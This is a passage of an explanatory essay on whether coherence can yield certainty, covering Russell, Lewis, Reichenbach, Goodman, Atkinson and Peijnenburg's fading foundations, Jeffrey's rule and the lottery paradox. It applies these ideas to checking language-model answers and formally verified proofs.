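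This looks like a counterexample to Russell, but the certainty comes from the two rules. To see this, we can treat the rules as statements that may themselves be true or false. (Logicians count an if-statement as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.)

| Anna came | Ben came | Exactly one of them came | If Anna came, Ben came |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True |
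| True | False | True | False |
| False | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | True |

Every row is a consistent set of labels for the four statements, so consistency alone gives us no reason to choose the row in which only Ben came. We choose it because we already accept both rules, and it is the only row in which both are true.

If we are not certain of the rules, we are not certain of the conclusion either. Suppose we are 95% sure that exactly one of Anna and Ben came, and 98% sure that Ben came if Anna did. Ben can have stayed away only if at least one of these rules is false. The probability of that is at most 5% + 2% = 7%, so the probability that Ben came is at least 93%.

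Similarly, a properly made sudoku has only one solution, so a careful solver can be sure of all 81 digits. But if the newspaper misprints a clue, the solver may find a grid that obeys every rule and still differs from the one the setter intended. The solver can't tell from the grid's consistency that the clue was wrong.

Constraints on a language model's answers also need support from outside the model. For example, people supplied the logical rules in internal coherence maximization, which they know from arithmetic and logic rather than from the model's agreement with itself.

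If a model rejects three of the four options in a multiple-choice question, the remaining option must be right only if one of the four is right and the model was right to reject the other three. If both assumptions came from the model, they would be two more uncertain answers.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can give much more certainty than any vote. A mathematician or an AI system can write the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean then checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the proof's starting assumptions.

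A theorem whose proof passes a proof checker is true as long as the axioms are true, the checker works correctly, and the formal statement means what people think it means. The author of the proof doesn't have to be reliable. A language model might produce a thousand faulty proofs before a good one, and the good one would be no weaker. By contrast, a thousand sampled answers that assert the theorem without proving it could all repeat the same mistake.

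Checking also reduces a source of doubt that Russell noticed in geometry. In *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion*, he pointed out that the steps from premise to conclusion must be obvious, as well as the axioms. In difficult reasoning, the steps often aren't obvious. If a person has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, a proof with 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. A proof checker makes such mistakes extremely unlikely.

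According to Mayo-Wilson, Russell thought that the conclusions of mathematics were often more certain than its axioms. This differs from the natural view that mathematicians are certain of the axioms and that theorems get their certainty from the axioms through proofs. In Russell's view, the most obvious truths of mathematics come somewhere in the middle of the system, and one of the main reasons to accept a set of axioms is that familiar mathematics follows from them.

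Russell had good reason to be careful about axioms. The logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from principles that seemed reasonable, and Russell found that they led to a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker that made no mistakes but used Frege's axioms could accept a proof that 22 + 59 = 237.

Mathematicians have used today's axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, so a theorem with a checked proof is about as certain as anything in mathematics. But support for the axioms' consistency still has to come from outside them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, nobody can prove its consistency from those axioms alone.

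### The dispute between Lewis and Reichenbach

Russell held that agreement can't produce certainty without some certainty to start with. C. I. Lewis, who used the example of the lying witnesses, made a stronger claim in 1946, writing that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace Lewis's argument to a 1929 book. Lewis thought that calling a claim probable means calling it probable given some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it depends on further evidence, and so on. He argued that the series must end in something certain, because otherwise the probability of the original claim would shrink to zero.

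Lewis found this certainty in immediate experience. A person who sees a table could be dreaming, but he thought they couldn't be wrong about how things look to them at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007) notes that he treated such experiences as certain in several senses, including that nobody can doubt them and that they need no verification. He didn't call this awareness knowledge, because he thought that knowledge should contrast with possible error and that no error was possible here.

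Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, argued with Lewis about this from 1930 onwards, first in letters and then in public. Reichenbach thought that knowledge did not need to start from anything certain. In 1938 he described human knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". He thought the demand for certainty was left over from rationalism, the tradition that modelled all knowledge on mathematics.

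The two men and Nelson Goodman, a former student of Lewis, debated the question at a conference in December 1951, and their papers appeared in 1952. Lewis accused Reichenbach of reviving the coherence theory. He argued that probabilities could not justify one another unless some of them were justified independently.

Goodman also rejected the need for certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he held that people can revise even their simplest judgements about experience if these conflict with enough of the other things they accept. In his 1952 paper, he argued that some statements need credibility of their own but need not be certain.

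Lewis's own account of memory comes close to Goodman's position. Lewis thought a person can be certain that they seem to remember something, but not that it happened. He still gave memories some credibility simply because people have them. If a memory can start with some credibility without being certain, it isn't obvious why other evidence can't.

### An endless chain of support

Lewis's argument that the probability would shrink to zero contains a mathematical mistake. Suppose each claim in a chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim, its support, is true. Lewis multiplied such probabilities together. After 20 links the product is about 0.12, and it keeps shrinking as the chain gets longer.

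But this product is the probability that every claim in the chain is true, assuming that the last one is. A claim can also be true when its support is false. Suppose that this happens with a probability of 0.2. If the support has a probability of *s*, the probability of the claim is

0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*.

The claim's probability can't be less than 0.2 or more than 0.9, whatever happens further along the chain. In *Probability without certainty*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) use the lower bound to argue against Lewis that a claim's probability can't be zero if it has some chance of being true whether or not its support is true.

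To find the probability of a claim at the end of a long chain, we apply the formula again and again. If the claim at the far end is certainly true, the next one has a probability of 0.9, the one after that 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.83, and so on. The table also shows what happens if the claim at the far end is certainly false:

| Number of links | Probability if the far end is true | Probability if the far end is false |
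|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 68% | 65% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 66.6% |

Both columns approach two thirds. This is the only probability the formula leaves unchanged, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3. Each link multiplies the distance from two thirds by 0.7, so after 20 links less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. An endless chain therefore gives the claim a definite probability without any certain starting point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

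In general, let *a* be the probability of each claim if its support is true, and *b* its probability if its support is false. The limit is

*b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

*Reichenbach's Posits Reposited* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2008) gives an example with bacteria. A bacterium has a mutation with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. Over many generations, the probability of having the mutation also approaches two thirds, but more slowly. After 150 generations, it is about 66% to 67% whether or not the first bacterium had the mutation.

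In a short chain, the starting point still matters. In another example, a man in Northern Ireland has an 80% chance of being Anglican if his father was and a 10% chance if his father was not. His chance is 56% if his great-grandfather was Anglican, but only 22% if his great-grandfather was not.

Russell made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book. Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter in March 1949, and Russell admitted it the next month. Lewis, however, replied in 1952 that he doubted anyone could prove that an endless series leads to any probability other than zero. Reichenbach died the following year without publishing such a proof.

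### Where certainty returns

Endless chains refute Lewis's argument, but they don't refute Russell. In the example, the claim's probability is two thirds, and no chain of such links could raise it above 0.9.

Stronger links bring the limit closer to 1. With *b* still at 0.2, the limit is 95% if *a* is 0.99 and 99.5% if *a* is 0.999. It reaches 1 only if *a* is exactly 1, which means that each claim is certain to be true if the next one is. The chain then needs no certain premise at the far end, but it still depends on the certainty that Russell required, because every link has to be certain.

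If every claim in the chain has a probability of 1, no supporting claim has any probability of being false, so the usual definition of *b* would require dividing by zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat chains with links that are certain as exceptional. To keep *b* defined, its value must fall quickly towards zero along the chain, but then the far end's influence on the claim's probability no longer fades.

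### What supports the links

Critics have questioned whether the mathematics of endless chains shows anything about justification. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* looks at why someone would hold the beliefs in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, and finds no reason to think that an endless chain justifies them. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg fail to address the traditional problem of where justification ends.

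The bacteria example shows why the objection has force. A biologist who believes that a bacterium has a two-thirds chance of carrying the mutation bases this belief on experiments that measured how often mothers with and without the mutation had daughters with it, not on the bacterium's ancestors' ancestors. Two thirds is the share of mutants that these rates produce in the long run.

A defender of foundations could therefore argue that the numbers 0.99 and 0.02 are the real foundation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that these numbers are very different from the basic beliefs that philosophers like Lewis wanted. Each one is only about what to expect if something else is true, and scientists can question it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't object to calling the numbers a foundation in this weaker sense.

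This reply is reasonable, but it means that an endless chain can't replace evidence from outside it. If one of a language model's answers supports another, we need to know how often the second is right when the first is right, and how often it is right when the first is wrong. The model's agreement with itself doesn't provide these numbers. Researchers could measure them on questions with known answers, but the measurement would be an uncertain premise from outside the chain.

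### Whether any premise is certain

If certainty has to start somewhere, is anything certain enough to start from? In *Knowledge, Error, and Probable Opinion*, Russell thought that someone who sees the sun shining is directly aware of a fact, and that they could not be aware of it in this way if it weren't a fact. In his view, a judgement that corresponds to such a fact must be true.

But to judge that the sun is shining, the person has to separate what they see into parts, "the sun" and "shining", and combine them in a thought. They can make a mistake here. Russell therefore admitted that even when a fact is self-evident in the strongest sense, a judgement about it is not absolutely infallible, because it may not match the fact.

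He also described a weaker kind of self-evidence that comes in degrees. If we listen to a horse trotting away along a hard road, at first we are completely sure that we hear its hoofs. Later we wonder whether the sound is our own heartbeat, and eventually we are sure that we hear nothing, but there is no sharp point at which our original certainty ends.

Russell still thought we may take the simplest truths of logic and arithmetic as quite certain, along with the existence of our more noticeable sensations. But he also wrote that some doubt affects all our knowledge of truths. If so, nobody can meet his condition for absolute certainty in the sense of infallibility. His claim about coherence would remain true, but it would describe a kind of certainty that no system of beliefs has.

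This problem also applies to logical truths. Probability theory gives each a probability of 1, but people can be wrong about which statements are logical truths, as Frege was about his axioms. Lewis also accepted that we can overlook what our own concepts imply, although he thought we could correct such mistakes just by thinking harder.

### Learning from uncertain evidence

Ordinary use of Bayes' rule treats new evidence as certain once it has arrived. If no evidence is certain, we need another way to learn from it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed one, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg relate to Reichenbach's approach. For a claim *A* and a piece of uncertain evidence *E*, Jeffrey's rule is

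new *P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* given *E*) × new *P*(*E*) + *P*(*A* given not *E*) × new *P*(not *E*).

Suppose a historian wants to know whether a couple married in a certain village. The probability that they did is 0.9 if the parish register records the wedding and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before looking, the historian thinks the register is as likely as not to record it, so the probability that the couple married there is 0.55.

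The page is badly faded. The historian can just make out what looks like the right names and becomes 80% sure that the page records the wedding. Jeffrey's rule gives a new probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. If the page had clearly shown the entry, the result would have been 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires. Jeffrey's rule assumes that looking at the page changes only how probable the entry is, and doesn't change how much the entry would show about the wedding.

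The historian has learned something although no statement became certain. This answers Lewis's claim that probable knowledge needs certain evidence. But Lewis could still ask why the historian should be 80% sure rather than 60%. Jeffrey's rule takes this number as an input and doesn't justify it.

The number also has to reflect support that doesn't come from the evidence's fit with the claim, though the evidence doesn't have to be certain. If the historian read the faded names as the right ones partly because they already believed in the wedding, the rule would count that belief twice.

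### Knowledge without certainty

Most philosophers today are fallibilists, who hold that a person can know something even if their evidence doesn't completely rule out error. A traveller who has checked the timetable knows when the train leaves, although the timetable could contain a misprint. A fallibilist would see agreement's inability to produce certainty as only a minor objection to relying on it, because hardly anything else can produce certainty either.

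Lewis was a fallibilist about ordinary beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a belief can count as knowledge if it is true and well enough justified. He also thought agreement could help a belief meet this standard. When several beliefs already have some probability, and each would become more probable if the others were true, the whole group can become "practically certain", meaning certain enough to act on.

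Coherentists can similarly accept that agreement never raises a probability to 1 and reply that justification doesn't require certainty. But they still have to explain how beliefs with no support of their own could become probable at all, which was the difficulty with BonJour's witnesses.

Russell's later view combined both ideas. Mayo-Wilson quotes a passage from 1948 that compares knowledge to a bridge on many piers. The piers hold up the road, and girders between them help each pier stand firm. The piers represent claims with some credibility of their own, the girders represent the support these claims give each other, and the road represents what we infer from them. On this view, no single claim has to be certain, but agreement among claims can't support a conclusion if none of them has any credibility of its own.

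Accepting answers that are merely very probable can lead to inconsistent beliefs, a problem Henry Kyburg described in 1961 that became known as the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If 99.9% is enough for belief, we should believe that each ticket will lose. But we also know that one of them will win, so these beliefs can't all be true.

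A fallibilist must therefore either deny that high probability is always enough for belief or accept that a reasonable person's beliefs can contradict one another. The same problem could arise with a model's answers. Any method that rejected the whole set of lottery answers for inconsistency would discard 999 true answers to remove one false one.
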